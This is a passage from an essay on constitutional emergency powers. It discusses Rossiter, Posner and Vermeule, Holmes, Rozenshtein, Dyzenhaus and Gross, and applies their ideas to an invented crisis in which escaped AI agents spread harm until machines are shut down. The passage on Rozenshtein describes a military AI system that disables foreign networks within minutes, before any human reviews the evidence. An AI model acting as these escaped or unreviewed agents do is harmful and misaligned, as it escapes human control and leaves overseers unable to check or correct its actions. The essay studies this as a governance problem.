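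The requirement of legality raises the question of how far a constitution should provide for emergencies in advance. If it provides too little, officials will break the law to save the country and show everyone that the law can be broken, but if it provides too much, they will use emergency powers whenever they face a difficult problem. Rossiter thought Article 48 of the Weimar constitution had made dictatorship too easy. He preferred statutes like Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920, which specified the purpose, powers and limits.

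### Beginning and ending

Two of Rossiter's eleven criteria bar the emergency ruler from deciding when his own power begins or ends. The main reason is that people who stand to gain power are poor judges of whether they need it. Rossiter observed that executives usually ask for more power than they need, and he did not expect the courts to stop them. He repeated a joke by the political scientist Carl Friedrich that there might have been no crisis in 1933 if President Roosevelt had had to hand the emergency powers to somebody else. The joke is unfair, since the banks really had closed, but one can still ask any leader who seeks special powers whether he would want them if his rival were going to use them.

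There is another reason why someone other than the ruler needs to decide when an emergency ends. An emergency usually starts with a visible event, such as a battle or a bank run, and others can check the ruler's account of it. Months later, the danger may have shrunk to something that only his own officials claim to see. By then he also has staff and habits that depend on the emergency.

Rossiter knew that American practice had not followed this rule. "The greatest of constitutional dictators was self-appointed," he wrote of Lincoln, though he thought Lincoln had no alternative in 1861. He added that few Americans seemed to realise that nearly all of their President's emergency powers took effect when the President himself proclaimed an emergency, and he was sure this made their use more frequent. The French state of siege came closest to his rule in theory, because the legislature declared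 it and the executive carried it out.

Even there, separate institutions may not judge independently. Rossiter pointed out that a prime minister with a disciplined majority can usually get the declaration he wants. A legislature can also be too willing to give up its power. In the 1930s the French parliament kept passing enabling acts, which Rossiter blamed on its irresponsibility. A body that gains no power by declaring an emergency may still be glad to give someone else an unpopular job.

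Rossiter proposed a compromise for the United States, in which the President would declare an emergency provisionally and Congress would have to vote at once on whether to confirm it. Only Congress could end the emergency. This arrangement breaks Rossiter's rule until Congress votes, because the President would be governing under an emergency he had declared himself.

In 1976 Congress adopted something like the second half of this rule in the National Emergencies Act, which originally let the two houses end an emergency without the President's signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not change people's legal rights by votes that bypass the President. Congress then replaced the procedure with the one used now, a joint resolution that the President can veto.

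Rossiter also wanted to leave the President's inherent emergency power "intact and untrammeled", which is harder to reconcile with his rule. Lincoln had used this power to blockade the South without waiting for Congress. Rossiter thought that if someone must be able to act without precedent, or even against the constitution, it had to be the President. He seems to have wanted strict rules for ordinary emergencies and few limits on the President in the very worst ones, but the President would also decide which kind he was facing.

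### Dividing the roles in a modern state

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), included the separation of roles in a typology of emergency powers. In the constitutional model, which they trace to Rome, the constitution provides for a special regime in a crisis. The Roman version is distinctive because one body declares the emergency and another exercises the powers. In the legislative model, the legislature delegates special powers to the executive by ordinary statute, usually for a limited time. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that stable democracies now mostly rely on such statutes, even where their constitutions have an emergency clause.

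A constitution can provide for emergency powers without separating the role of declaring an emergency from that of governing it. Under Article 16 of the French constitution of 1958, the President decides whether there is an emergency, after consulting others, and then uses the powers himself. A statute can follow the Roman pattern more closely by letting one body declare an emergency and another act on it.

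Levinson and Balkin (2010) borrowed Rossiter's title for an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, with the subtitle *Its Dangers and Its Design*. Sanford Levinson, an American constitutional lawyer, had already written in *Our Constitution Gives Us the Worst of Both Worlds* (2008) that the President was in effect a "constitutional dictator" in some fields, particularly military and foreign policy. Their joint article defines a constitutional dictatorship as a system, or part of one, that lets a person or institution make binding decisions and apply them without timely legal checks. A court ruling two years later would not be a timely check, because it may punish an abuse but comes too late to prevent it.

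They contrast Rome with a typical American sequence. The President announces a crisis and asks Congress for new powers. Congress grants them and usually never repeals them, so they can be used later, sometimes in a very different situation. On this account, the President doesn't need to claim to be above the law, because Congress keeps giving him discretion that hardly anyone can review in practice.

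Levinson and Balkin also describe "distributed dictatorships", in which various officials and agencies hold nearly unreviewable power in their own fields. Their examples include the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis and the power of the Centers for Disease Control to impose quarantines. Dividing power by subject gives some protection, since the central bank can't impose a quarantine, but it doesn't separate those who declare an emergency from those who govern it. An agency that judges a disease to be dangerous and then orders the quarantine does both on a small scale. There is a good reason to let it do both, since the people who understand the disease work there.

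Levinson and Balkin conclude that lawmakers must design the structure of emergency power in advance, even though they often can't foresee the emergency itself. A modern state that wanted to follow Rome would need a body to declare emergencies that could meet within hours, would gain nothing from declaring one, and had no members whom the holder of the emergency powers could appoint or dismiss. A full legislature is independent when the opposition controls it, but it is slow. A small committee of legislators is quicker, but the government has fewer people to win over. Judges are hard to dismiss but have little practice at predicting disasters. Expert agencies have that practice, but they often answer to the executive or would use the emergency powers themselves. None of these bodies meets all the requirements, so the choice depends on whether one fears a false alarm or a late declaration more.

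### Who would enforce the criteria?

Rossiter's scheme gives nobody the specific job of enforcing the eleven criteria. If the emergency ruler ignores them, the people best placed to object may be the ones whose rights he has just suspended. Rossiter conceded that his list might look "doctrinaire in the extreme".

Rossiter relied on the legislature and, ultimately, the voters. He wanted Congress to stay in session through any long crisis, investigate how officials were using their powers, and enforce the criteria through its debates and votes. He blamed the Reichstag's long absences for much of the abuse of Article 48, and cited the British Parliament of 1942 as proof that a legislature could be useful in a war. He also insisted that elections should go ahead if at all possible. Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt both faced the voters during their wars.

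This is a reasonable answer for a country with a healthy legislature, but Rossiter himself explained how a disciplined majority can leave a legislature with no independent opinion. In that case, the criteria are least likely to work where people need them most. They can still help an opposition, a newspaper or a civil servant explain exactly what is wrong, because it is easier to show that a president has extended his own emergency than that he has become tyrannical.

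The other major objection is that temporary powers tend to last. Rossiter himself wrote that no constitutional government had ever used emergency powers without some permanent change, always towards a more powerful state. Scheppele (2023), in *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, goes further and argues that governments in an emergency typically alter the normal rules rather than suspend them, especially if the threat persists. The country may then have no earlier condition to return to, although Rossiter's last criterion assumes one.

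Rossiter replied that it is better to become one-tenth of a permanent dictatorship than to lose everything by refusing the risk. This is hard to deny for a single crisis, if the danger really is that great. But he expected many crises. If each took away a tenth of the remaining freedom, seven would take more than half, since 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48. Nobody can measure freedom in tenths, but the calculation shows why a trade-off that looks good in each crisis can turn out badly when repeated.

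Rudenstine (2013) titled his article revisiting Rossiter's book *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency*. An "imperial presidency" is one that has outgrown its constitutional limits, and Rossiter's book can be used to build one as well as to prevent one. A president who wants more power can quote the chapters on how Lincoln saved the Union and leave out the criteria. The president would have to leave out a lot, but Rossiter made this selective reading easier by asking that the President's inherent power stay free of limits.

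### Atomic war

Rossiter finished the book after Hiroshima, and the atomic bomb strengthened both sides of his argument. He did not think martial law could protect anyone from an atomic attack, but he thought it might be the only thing left to hold the country together "when it comes time to pick up the pieces". He believed that Americans had more to fear from atomic war, depression and rebellion than from anything a president might do to overcome these crises, and that the country's fate would depend on the presidency as an institution of constitutional dictatorship.

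Rossiter also thought that emergency powers might become the rule in the atomic age. He called this an unhappy prospect, but it is also a problem for his theory, because several of his criteria assume that a crisis ends and that people will recognise when it has. Writing in November 2001, Quirk noticed the same difficulty with the war on terrorism, since officials were saying that normal conditions would not return and most of the criteria cannot be met in an emergency without an end.

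A few years after the book came out, Rossiter applied its principles to atomic war in an article that Quirk quotes. By then he trusted less in legal procedures than in the American people, and wrote that "political maturity, not paper" would save the system. He had a point, since the Roman rules also stopped working once powerful men no longer felt bound by them. But a warning of a missile attack leaves only minutes for a decision, too little time for even a politically mature public to take part. Citizens can only influence who holds the office and what instructions the officers have received beforehand.

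### Hour 12 and day 75

To apply Rossiter's rule to the invented AI emergency, suppose that the constitution lets a standing committee of nine legislators, drawn from the government and the opposition, declare a technological emergency. The head of the national cybersecurity agency can order machines shut down only after the committee votes to declare one, and she can neither appoint nor dismiss its members. In the United States, this arrangement would probably require a constitutional amendment because of the *Chadha* ruling.

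At hour 12 the company reports a 40% chance of spreading harm. The committee meets by video and questions the company's engineers, the agency head and a hospital director. At hour 15 it votes to declare an emergency. The declaration sets the task of stopping these agents, covers only the machines that may be running them and lapses after 30 days. The agency head then decides which machines to shut down first and how long an intensive care ward has to prepare. If she uses the declaration to ban all large AI models, she exceeds her task as Manlius did, who was appointed only to drive a nail, and the committee can tell her that it did not appoint her to do this.

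The committee's hearing has taken three hours, so if the number of agents doubles every hour, there are now eight times as many as when the company reported them. Under Rossiter's compromise, the president could have declared a provisional emergency at hour 12 and had the machines off by hour 13, with the legislature voting the next day. That works better against the agents but does little to protect the hospitals, which suffer much of the harm in the first day. If the legislature refuses to confirm the emergency, it can switch the machines back on, but it can't undo a death in a ward that lost its systems. A provisional declaration therefore works best when the early measures are easy to reverse.

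By day 75 the committee has renewed the emergency twice, and the current term ends on day 90. The agency head wants another renewal. Nobody has seen an agent for weeks, but she can't prove that none remain. She may be sincere, but she knows that people will blame her if she releases the machines and the agents come back, whereas keeping the machines off harms thousands of patients and customers who may never connect that harm with her. Under Rossiter's rule she can give the committee her opinion but has no vote.

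The committee can't tell from the rule how to vote. Rossiter said that an emergency must not outlast the crisis, but he did not say who has to prove that the crisis is over. He put the burden of proof on whoever wants to start an emergency, and the same reasoning would apply to anyone who wants to continue one. The agency head would then have to offer some evidence that agents remain.

The committee members may still renew the emergency, even though they gain no power by it, because they could be blamed if they let it end and the agents reappeared a week later. Separating the roles removes the temptation to hold on to power but not this fear of blame. An automatic lapse helps, because the machines come back on unless five of the nine members vote to keep them off. If a hidden agent turns up on day 100, the agency head has to ask the committee again.

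## Posner and Vermeule's case for leaving the judgment to the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would let the executive decide whether there is an emergency and would ask legislators and judges to accept its decision, whereas Rossiter would have made the head of the cybersecurity agency wait for a committee's vote. *Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule 2007) defended what American institutions had mostly done in past emergencies, when the president acted, Congress went along and the courts deferred. Most other scholars who had noticed this pattern regretted it.

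The book is about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration detained people without charge, tapped Americans' phones without warrants and used coercive interrogation, and for several years the courts did little to stop it. Posner and Vermeule wanted to settle who should judge whether such measures were wise, and said they had no opinion on the wisdom of any particular one.

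### The tradeoff and the deference

Posner and Vermeule's tradeoff thesis is that a government that already acts sensibly can increase security only by reducing liberty. Their deference thesis is that courts and Congress should defer to the executive more in an emergency than in normal times, because the executive is better placed to respond to threats.

Suppose a government is looking for a bomb factory. If the police search no homes, it expects 30 deaths. If they search the thousand most suspicious homes, it expects 12, and if they search two thousand, it expects 6. Suppose also that the government considers a hundred searches as bad as one death. The first thousand searches are worthwhile, because they save 18 lives and do as much harm as 10 deaths. The second thousand do the same harm but save only 6 lives, so the police should stop at a thousand. If the danger then doubles, the expected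 deaths become 60, 24 and 12. The second thousand searches now save 12 lives, so the police should carry them out too. When the danger falls back to its old level, they should return to a thousand.

These options lie on what Posner and Vermeule call the security-liberty frontier. A government that chose homes at random might need two thousand searches to bring the expected deaths down from 30 to 12. It would be inside the frontier, since it could choose homes better and search half as many without putting anyone in more danger. The tradeoff thesis applies to such a government only once it stops wasting searches.

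So a lot depends on whether real governments are on the frontier. In passages from the book reprinted in the *Online Symposium* of the legal blog Opinio Juris, Posner and Vermeule describe a government that would be on it. Such a government makes no systematic errors of reasoning, aims at the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to increase security when the emergency began.

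Posner and Vermeule conclude that judges should uphold an emergency measure if the government has any rational basis for it, which in practice means almost always. They argue that a judge, who has less information and experience than the executive, can't tell its good choices from its bad ones and may make things worse by trying. They don't claim that the executive will always choose well.

Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, gives the reasons in more detail. In normal times, if a dangerous new drug appears, the executive can't lock up the dealers until Congress has banned the drug and the courts have convicted them. In an emergency this takes too long. The executive is a hierarchy, so it can act quickly, and it has people with training and experience in security. It can also keep secrets, whereas Congress and the courts normally work in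 public and lose some of their value when they don't. Posner thinks that critics exaggerate the risk of abuse, because a president wants to win elections and can't hide from voters whether terrorists have killed anyone.

Posner admits that the deference thesis can be weak or strong. In the weak form, judges give the executive the benefit of the doubt for a while. Hardly anyone objects to this, since courts already let the government do more when the stakes are higher. The rational-basis test is a much stronger form of deference, under which the government wins nearly every case.

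### Who says that there is an emergency?

If courts should defer more in an emergency, somebody has to decide when there is one. In *Accommodating emergencies*, an earlier article, Posner and Vermeule describe two ways for a court to defer. A judge could first find that an emergency exists and then accept any measure with a rational basis. Or the judge could give more weight to the government's interests whenever there is danger, without any formal finding. They take no position on which is better, because they care about how much courts defer and not about the legal formula.

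But the choice between these methods determines who decides that there is an emergency. Under the first method, the judge decides. If the judge also defers to the president on whether there is an emergency, the president can obtain deference by asserting the fact that is supposed to justify it. The rational-basis test would stop a president who had no evidence at all, but few presidents will lack any evidence.

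Critics also asked who decides when the emergency ends, and what would stop a president from prolonging it forever. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Online Symposium*, answered that in the broad sense the emergency never ends. They argued that the immediate crisis after the 2001 attacks had perhaps passed, but that terrorists could now reach the United States more easily and kill more people, which justified a permanent shift of power to the president. They thought the useful question was whether he was using his powers against terrorists or against ordinary people. They relied on elections, political competition and what the public can find out about the government to answer it.

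This reply is candid, but it changes what Posner and Vermeule are defending. Their deference thesis was that the executive should get extra latitude in emergencies. If the emergency is permanent, there is no normal period to compare it with, and they are arguing for a stronger presidency. They were content with that, and said that a rival plan by the law professor Bruce Ackerman, under which each extension of an emergency would need a larger legislative majority, would also strengthen the president, though less and with more procedure.

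### Panic, minorities and powers that stay

Civil libertarians have three general reasons to expect governments to choose badly in an emergency, and Posner and Vermeule reject all of them.

One objection to deferring to the executive is that panicked officials may overestimate what a harsh measure will achieve and forget the harm it does. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also improve decisions, because it gets officials to act on dangers they had been ignoring. They add that judges get frightened too, and that no group of decision-makers can escape panic without unacceptable drawbacks. They have a point about the first days, when a judge has watched the same news as the president. But a judge who hears the case a year later has had time to calm down, and *Terror in the Balance* itself opens by observing that judges become bolder as emergencies fade.

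Another reason is that a majority may restrict a minority's liberty to make itself safer. Posner and Vermeule answer that the same theory could also predict too much liberty, presumably because a majority in little danger may not want to make sacrifices to protect others. *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* argues that democracy is no more likely to fail in this way during an emergency than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct the failure then.

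The internment of Japanese Americans is the obvious counterexample. In *Online Symposium*, Louis Fisher of the Library of Congress noted that Posner and Vermeule declined to say whether the internment was justified. They thought they lacked the expertise to judge it even in hindsight, though they called the Supreme Court's decision on it "notorious". If nobody outside the executive can judge a measure more than sixty years later, neither mistakes nor successes can count as evidence for or against deference. Fisher asked why they presumed that the executive's actions were valid, and he listed cases in which presidents had been wrong about the facts. Truman thought that China would stay out of the Korean War, Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam after an attack that never happened, and George W. Bush justified the invasion of Iraq with false claims about weapons.

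The third worry is that emergency powers work like a ratchet, with each emergency adding powers that never go away. Posner and Vermeule think this theory lacks a mechanism. Its supporters need to explain what makes powers grow and then keeps them from shrinking, and why sensible people would agree to temporary measures they could see would last. In *Accommodating emergencies*, they attribute the growth of executive power to long-term changes in technology and population, and point out that individual rights may have grown too.

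Posner and Vermeule deny the ratchet, yet they predicted that the powers acquired after 2001 would be permanent. This may seem inconsistent, but they can reply that these powers would last because the danger had lasted. The difficulty is that powers increase and stay in place under both a ratchet and a justified permanent change. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the danger is still there, and Posner and Vermeule would have everyone defer to the executive on that question.

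### The Executive Unbound

In 2010 Posner and Vermeule published a broader book, *The Executive Unbound*. Healy, reviewing it for a conservative magazine, says it attacks "liberal legalism", the view that laws made by legislatures and guarded by courts do and should constrain the executive. Posner and Vermeule thought this view no longer described the United States. In a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Posner wrote that executive primacy had replaced the old separation of powers and left Congress and the courts with only a marginal role.

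Posner and Vermeule's evidence includes statutes meant to control the president. According to a review in Law & Liberty, they consider the War Powers Act of 1973, which restricts military action without Congress's approval, a dead letter. They think the Administrative Procedure Act, which regulates how agencies make decisions, has survived because it is flexible enough to let the government do whatever it needs to.

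Posner's later article describes how President Obama worked around a statute in 2011. The head of the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the president on the law, told Obama that keeping American forces in action over Libya would violate the War Powers Act. Obama disregarded the advice, relying in part on other officials who disagreed with it. Posner concludes that offices inside the executive can't bind the president either, because he can always ignore them.

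Posner and Vermeule argue that politics and public opinion now limit the president, in some ways more than ever. Vermeule also denies that a dominant executive leads to dictatorship. He cites a finding by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his collaborators that no democracy had slid into authoritarianism once its average income exceeded about $6,000 a year, in 1995 dollars. Weimar Germany was below that level and the United States was far above it. But a country can imprison thousands of people for no good reason while remaining a democracy.

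The need for public trust also constrains a president. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) point out that voters can't see the secret information behind a president's policies, and that a dishonest president would offer the same assurances as an honest one. If voters can't tell the two apart, they may refuse to give either of them the powers that an honest one needs. So an honest president has a reason to take steps that a dishonest one would want to avoid. He can appoint members of the other party, set up independent commissions, open up his decision-making or accept strict liability for abuses. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that the main drawback of these measures is that the president usually gives up some control.

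These methods help voters judge whether a president is honest, but not whether the president is right. One objection, raised in a review published by the Mises Institute, is that a leader may sincerely want to serve the public and still be badly mistaken about how to do it. For example, a president who honestly believes that a harmless program threatens the power grid would pass every test of sincerity.

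Posner and Vermeule may also draw too sharp a contrast between law and politics. Because there was a statute for Obama's lawyers to interpret, his critics could accuse him of ignoring their advice. Voters rarely know enough to judge a military operation, but they can understand that a president has missed a legal deadline. Even a law that no court enforces can strengthen the political limits on a president by giving the opposition something definite to complain about.

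The financial crisis of 2008 also complicates Posner and Vermeule's case. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012), a review of *The Executive Unbound*, opens in the White House on 25 September 2008, ten days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The government wanted far more money from Congress to rescue the banks. Posner cites the law that followed as a case of Congress voting on a bill that it had not written, debated or even read. He may be right that its members had little influence on the contents, but even in a panic the administration had to ask Congress for the money.

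### Does less liberty bring more security?

A common objection to the tradeoff thesis is that governments often take away liberty without gaining any security. If the police detain a thousand people and none of them is a terrorist, liberty has fallen and security may not have changed. The legal scholar David Cole has pressed this point against the Bush administration, and his book with Jules Lobel is titled *Less Safe, Less Free*.

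Posner and Vermeule can answer that the tradeoff exists only on the frontier, so these useless detentions show that the government was inside it. That is correct, but it makes the tradeoff thesis less useful, because a critic can accept that a perfectly sensible government would face a tradeoff and still doubt that the actual government is that sensible. In *Foolish Deference* (2007), the law professor Aziz Huq pointed out that proposals from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, were still waiting in Congress almost three years after its report. A country with that many improvements left to make was probably not on the frontier.

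A contributor to *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (Opinio Juris, 2007) argued that whether a president cares about the whole population and will give back liberty after a crisis is a question of fact, so one has to look at what presidents have done. The contributor thought that the Bush administration failed this test and wasn't sure how many earlier ones would have passed.

In *In Case of Emergency*, the law professor Stephen Holmes (2009) goes further and rejects the image of liberty and security on opposite sides of a scale. He thinks it implies, without argument, that liberty can never make people safer. For instance, courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, which sometimes helps a guilty person go free. But the rule also discourages the police from breaking into innocent people's homes, and people who trust the police are more likely to tell them about a plot. Holmes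 also complains that defenders of executive discretion are selective about which liberties they would sacrifice. They discuss privacy and the rights of suspects at length but say much less about the freedom to trade in weapons, although restricting that might also prevent attacks.

Posner and Vermeule could fit the first of these points into their diagram. If respecting a right makes people safer, a sensible government will respect it, and the tradeoff begins only after that. But the benefits of trust are slow and hard to measure, while an arrest produces an immediate result, so an executive that voters judge by whether there has been an attack has good reason to favour the arrest.

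### The nurses and the president

Holmes also attacks the assumption that an emergency calls for discretion. His daughter was once in a coma after a fall and needed a blood transfusion. Two nurses hurried in. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from the medical chart, then they swapped and read again. They took the time to do this, despite the urgency, because hospitals have learned that people under pressure make fatal mistakes.

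Holmes concludes that urgency can be a reason to follow rules. People in a crisis freeze or fix their attention on one danger and miss another, and a rule they have practised reminds them of what they would otherwise forget. Rules also let a team coordinate without discussion. He distinguishes urgent threats from new ones. A bleeding patient needs help immediately, but the problem is familiar. Nuclear terrorism is a new threat, but it will last for decades, so there is plenty of time to consult other people.

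Posner replies that this gets the normal analysis backwards. A rule leaves out some of what matters in a particular case. A speed limit, for example, is the same for good and bad drivers. Rules make sense for situations that recur, because lawmakers can study many examples and get the rule roughly right. For unusual situations, a standard such as "drive carefully" works better. Hospitals give thousands of transfusions, but nothing like the 2001 attacks had happened before, and the government didn't know how many terrorists were in the country or what they planned to do next. Even the rule that medical staff must wash their hands has exceptions, such as when the tap water might be contaminated.

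Posner also doubts that Congress could have helped write new rules after the attacks. Doctors can develop a protocol slowly and in public because patients have no reason to outwit it, but terrorists would benefit from knowing how the government intends to find them. He adds that the Bush administration did have protocols. One memo specified how many seconds an interrogator could pour water over a prisoner's face. Posner notes that the executive wrote and revised such rules by itself, which he thinks secrecy required. The memo seems to me a better argument for Holmes, since a detailed protocol protects no one if only the people who want to use the technique review it.

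Posner and Holmes are partly talking about different rules. Posner is right that nobody could have written instructions for an attack that nobody had imagined. But Holmes also recommends rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery, which doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the disease. Holmes thinks that secrecy and speed help when the government carries out a policy but probably do more harm than good when it is still working out how serious a new threat is. Posner's best answer is that the government sometimes has to do both at once.

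### Emergencies without end

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) warned that AI could remove an unwritten limit on emergency power. He observed that courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies, and argued that the system still worked because emergencies were rare and eventually ended. He thinks AI will give attackers an advantage over defenders and create a permanent state of heightened threat.

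In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign country uses AI to attack the power grid, banks or water supply. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency statutes and his inherent powers. The government begins to monitor network traffic with AI and to screen financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the surveillance continues and is ready for the next emergency. Rozenshtein adds that the president's AI systems may soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency.

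The prediction that emergencies will never end is a problem for the claim that a government restores liberty as readily as it takes it away. Rozenshtein also describes the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule said the ratchet theory lacked, in which the government builds a surveillance system for one crisis and still has it for the next. This does not refute Posner and Vermeule, since they had already accepted that the emergency in the broad sense might be permanent. But it is a problem for Posner's reply to Holmes. If AI crises keep recurring, Congress will have many examples to learn from, and by Posner's own reasoning it should then write rules for them. Posner could answer that each attack might still be new in kind.

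Rozenshtein asserts that attackers will have the advantage but gives little evidence for it in the lecture. He also says that automated systems already block more than a billion suspicious connection requests to the federal government every year. Most of these presumably never become emergencies, so constant attacks don't necessarily create a permanent emergency.

His warning about the president's own AI systems is more damaging, because it undermines the premise that the executive knows more than the other branches. He borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks for an AI system that nobody can fully explain, operating inside a government agency that keeps its work secret. In another of his examples, an American military system detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and calculates a 99.7% probability that the probe is preparation for an attack.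 Within three minutes, the system disables foreign military networks under authority that officials delegated beforehand, and the president does not learn of it until breakfast.

A judge who deferred to the executive in this case would be accepting a conclusion that no official had reached. The executive was to be trusted because experienced people had studied secret evidence and because the president would answer to voters for the result. Here the president would still have to answer for using the system, but no experienced person would have looked at the evidence. The argument from speed would be stronger here, though, since no human could have replied in three minutes.

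A defender of deference might compare the system to a medical scanner, which a doctor can rely on without understanding the physics because she knows how often it has been right. This is reasonable if the system has a long record. But real attacks on this scale are rare, so there may be only a few cases to check. And if the government strikes back whenever the alarm sounds, it may never learn whether an attack was coming.

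### The executive certifies at hour 12

At hour 12 of the invented emergency, the company sends its 40% estimate to the head of the cybersecurity agency. She informs the president, who certifies an emergency, and the machines are off by hour 13, two hours before Rossiter's committee would have finished its hearing. At hour 14 a hospital asks a judge to have the machines switched back on. The judge asks only whether the government had a rational basis for the order, decides that the 40% estimate provides one, and dismisses the case.

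Speed is clearly a good reason to defer to the executive when an AI system is dangerous. Secrecy may be another, because AI agents that can read a public list of machines due for shutdown might move to other machines. The argument that the executive has better information is weaker here. In a terrorism case, the president has informants and intercepted phone calls that a judge has never seen, but in this case he has a memo from the company, which a judge could quickly read too.

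Suppose the executive has its own sources and can tell a real emergency from a false alarm eight times out of ten, while a judge can do so six times out of ten. A judge who replaced the executive's view with his own would then usually make things worse. If both have only the memo, they may well be right equally often, and the judge no longer has this reason to defer.

Relying on the memo also weakens the case for a second opinion, so it doesn't follow that the judge should step in. The two nurses could catch a mistake because one had the bag and the other had the chart. If both had read from the chart, they would only have confirmed what was written there. Likewise, a judge or a congressional committee can notice that the president has misread the memo, but can't tell from it whether the company should have written 10% instead of 40%.

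The company also has its own interests. If it had put the risk at 2% to protect its reputation, the president would probably have done nothing, and Congress and the courts would have accepted that. All three branches would then be deferring to the company. Posner's assurance that presidents must face the voters doesn't help much, because nobody elects the company's managers.

The argument from speed still supports deference, because somebody has to act on the memo before evening and the executive can do it fastest. If the agency has engineers who tested the model before the escape, or can send engineers to examine the company's records at hour 12, the executive will also soon know things that a judge doesn't. An agency that has done none of this hasn't earned deference on the facts. The president can claim a democratic mandate to decide how much harm to hospitals is acceptable, but so can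 Congress once it has had time to meet.

The president could make his decision more credible in the ways Posner and Vermeule suggest. He could show the memo to the opposition's leaders at hour 12, or promise that the government will compensate the hospitals if an independent commission later finds the certification unreasonable. Both would be risky for a president who was bluffing. An honest president might also hesitate to promise compensation, because the danger might have passed anyway and he can't be sure how a commission would judge that.

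By day 75 the argument from speed no longer applies either. Under the rational-basis test the president could still keep the machines off for years, since nobody can prove that the agents are gone. But Posner conceded in a footnote that the case for deference would be weaker if al-Qaeda attacked again, because people now knew more about it. After 75 days people also know more about the agents. A court has time to hear from the hospitals and to appoint its own technical experts, which Huq says courts can do. It can ask the agency how it has searched for the agents and what it found. If the agency can only produce another memo from the company, the judge has no reason to think the president knows better.

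## Dyzenhaus and Gross against a special emergency power

Rossiter wanted separate constitutional rules for emergencies. David Dyzenhaus and Oren Gross distrust such rules, for nearly opposite reasons. Dyzenhaus thinks ordinary law can govern an emergency, as long as officials have to justify their actions to someone independent. Gross thinks it sometimes can't, and that officials should then break the law openly and answer for it, because bending the law to fit the crisis would do more lasting damage.

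### The rule of law and rule by law

Dyzenhaus (2006), in *Schmitt v. Dicey*, asked whether states of emergency are inside or outside the legal order. Schmitt placed the exception outside it. A. V. Dicey, the Victorian scholar of the English constitution, placed emergencies inside it, since a soldier who shot a rioter had to satisfy an ordinary court that he had needed to shoot. But Dicey also believed that Parliament could make any law, so it could let ministers do as they pleased and they would be acting legally.

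In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus calls this mere rule by law, which requires only that some statute authorises what the official did. The rule of law, as he understands it, also requires officials to respect principles that judges have long read into statutes, such as the protection of personal liberty. He expects legislators and ministers, as well as judges, to uphold these principles.

He had earlier studied South African judges under apartheid. In 1963 a new statute let the police hold people for interrogation for up to ninety days, until a police commissioner thought they had answered every question satisfactorily. The limit applied to each arrest, so the police could rearrest the same person on the ninety-first day. One prisoner, Albie Sachs, who later became a judge of the Constitutional Court, wanted books and writing materials. The statute had no rules on prison conditions.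 Two judges in Cape Town thought that taking away his books amounted to punishment, and that the legislature could hardly have meant to punish someone no court had convicted. In *Rossouw v. Sachs* (1964), the country's highest court reversed them. Its judges reasoned that the statute was meant to put psychological pressure on prisoners, and that they should interpret it accordingly.

Dyzenhaus blames this ruling partly on politics, because the government had filled the court with compliant judges, and partly on a theory of law he calls constitutional positivism. Under this theory, the legislature is the only legitimate source of law, so when a statute is unclear, judges look for what the legislators probably intended. He later told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the judges bore some responsibility for the secrecy in which the police tortured people.

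### Black holes and grey holes

A legal black hole exists where the law itself removes legal control over the government, for example by exempting it from the usual rules or keeping the courts out. The ninety-day statute created one by forbidding any court to order a prisoner's release. A grey hole leaves some legal control, but so little that the government can do more or less what it wants. The dispute over Sachs's books fits this description, because he got a hearing and a carefully reasoned judgment, but neither restricted the police.

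Dyzenhaus considers grey holes more harmful than black ones. Anyone can see that a black hole lacks legal control, but in a grey hole the government can point to a hearing and claim to respect the rule of law. Dyzenhaus argues that the apartheid government could make this claim only because its judges took care to write proper legal reasons.

They had a British precedent in *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), where the House of Lords considered a wartime regulation that let a minister detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origins or associations. The majority held that the minister only had to think he had reasonable cause, so a prisoner could go to court but had almost nothing to argue about. Lord Atkin dissented because he thought judges had to be able to examine the minister's grounds.

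Dyzenhaus therefore thinks legal control is real only if the official must give reasons to a reviewer who can reject them. The reviewer need not be an ordinary court. In Britain, for example, members of the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, set up in 1997, can examine secret intelligence while a security-cleared lawyer argues for the person concerned. Even this arrangement could be a grey hole if the person never learns enough about the accusation to answer it.

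Dyzenhaus admits that judges' record in emergencies is at best ambiguous and at worst dismal. In his doctoral thesis he had treated Lord Atkin's dissent as the true English tradition, until an examiner pointed out that English judges after the war had mostly returned to the majority's approach. He still thinks the dissenters show what law can do. He is right that a judge's failure to apply a principle doesn't refute it, but a country deciding whom to trust in an emergency also needs to know how often judges fail. Gerstle and Isaac summarise a later essay in which Dyzenhaus accepts that legal norms can become empty if a government abandons its commitment to the rule of law. His theory would therefore have helped least in apartheid South Africa, the case that led him to develop it.

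### Breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, starts from the fear that laws made for a crisis will stay and spread. Most countries accommodate emergencies, either by passing special statutes or by reading exceptions into people's rights. Gross cites an account of Ireland, where the police got special powers against terrorists, stretched them, and then used them on ordinary criminals, until the legislature wrote the powers into ordinary criminal law. Israeli officials used emergency orders to end strikes because it was easier than negotiating. Yet Gross considers it naive or hypocritical to insist on applying ordinary law unchanged whatever happens, since a government that believes the nation is in danger will do what it thinks necessary anyway.

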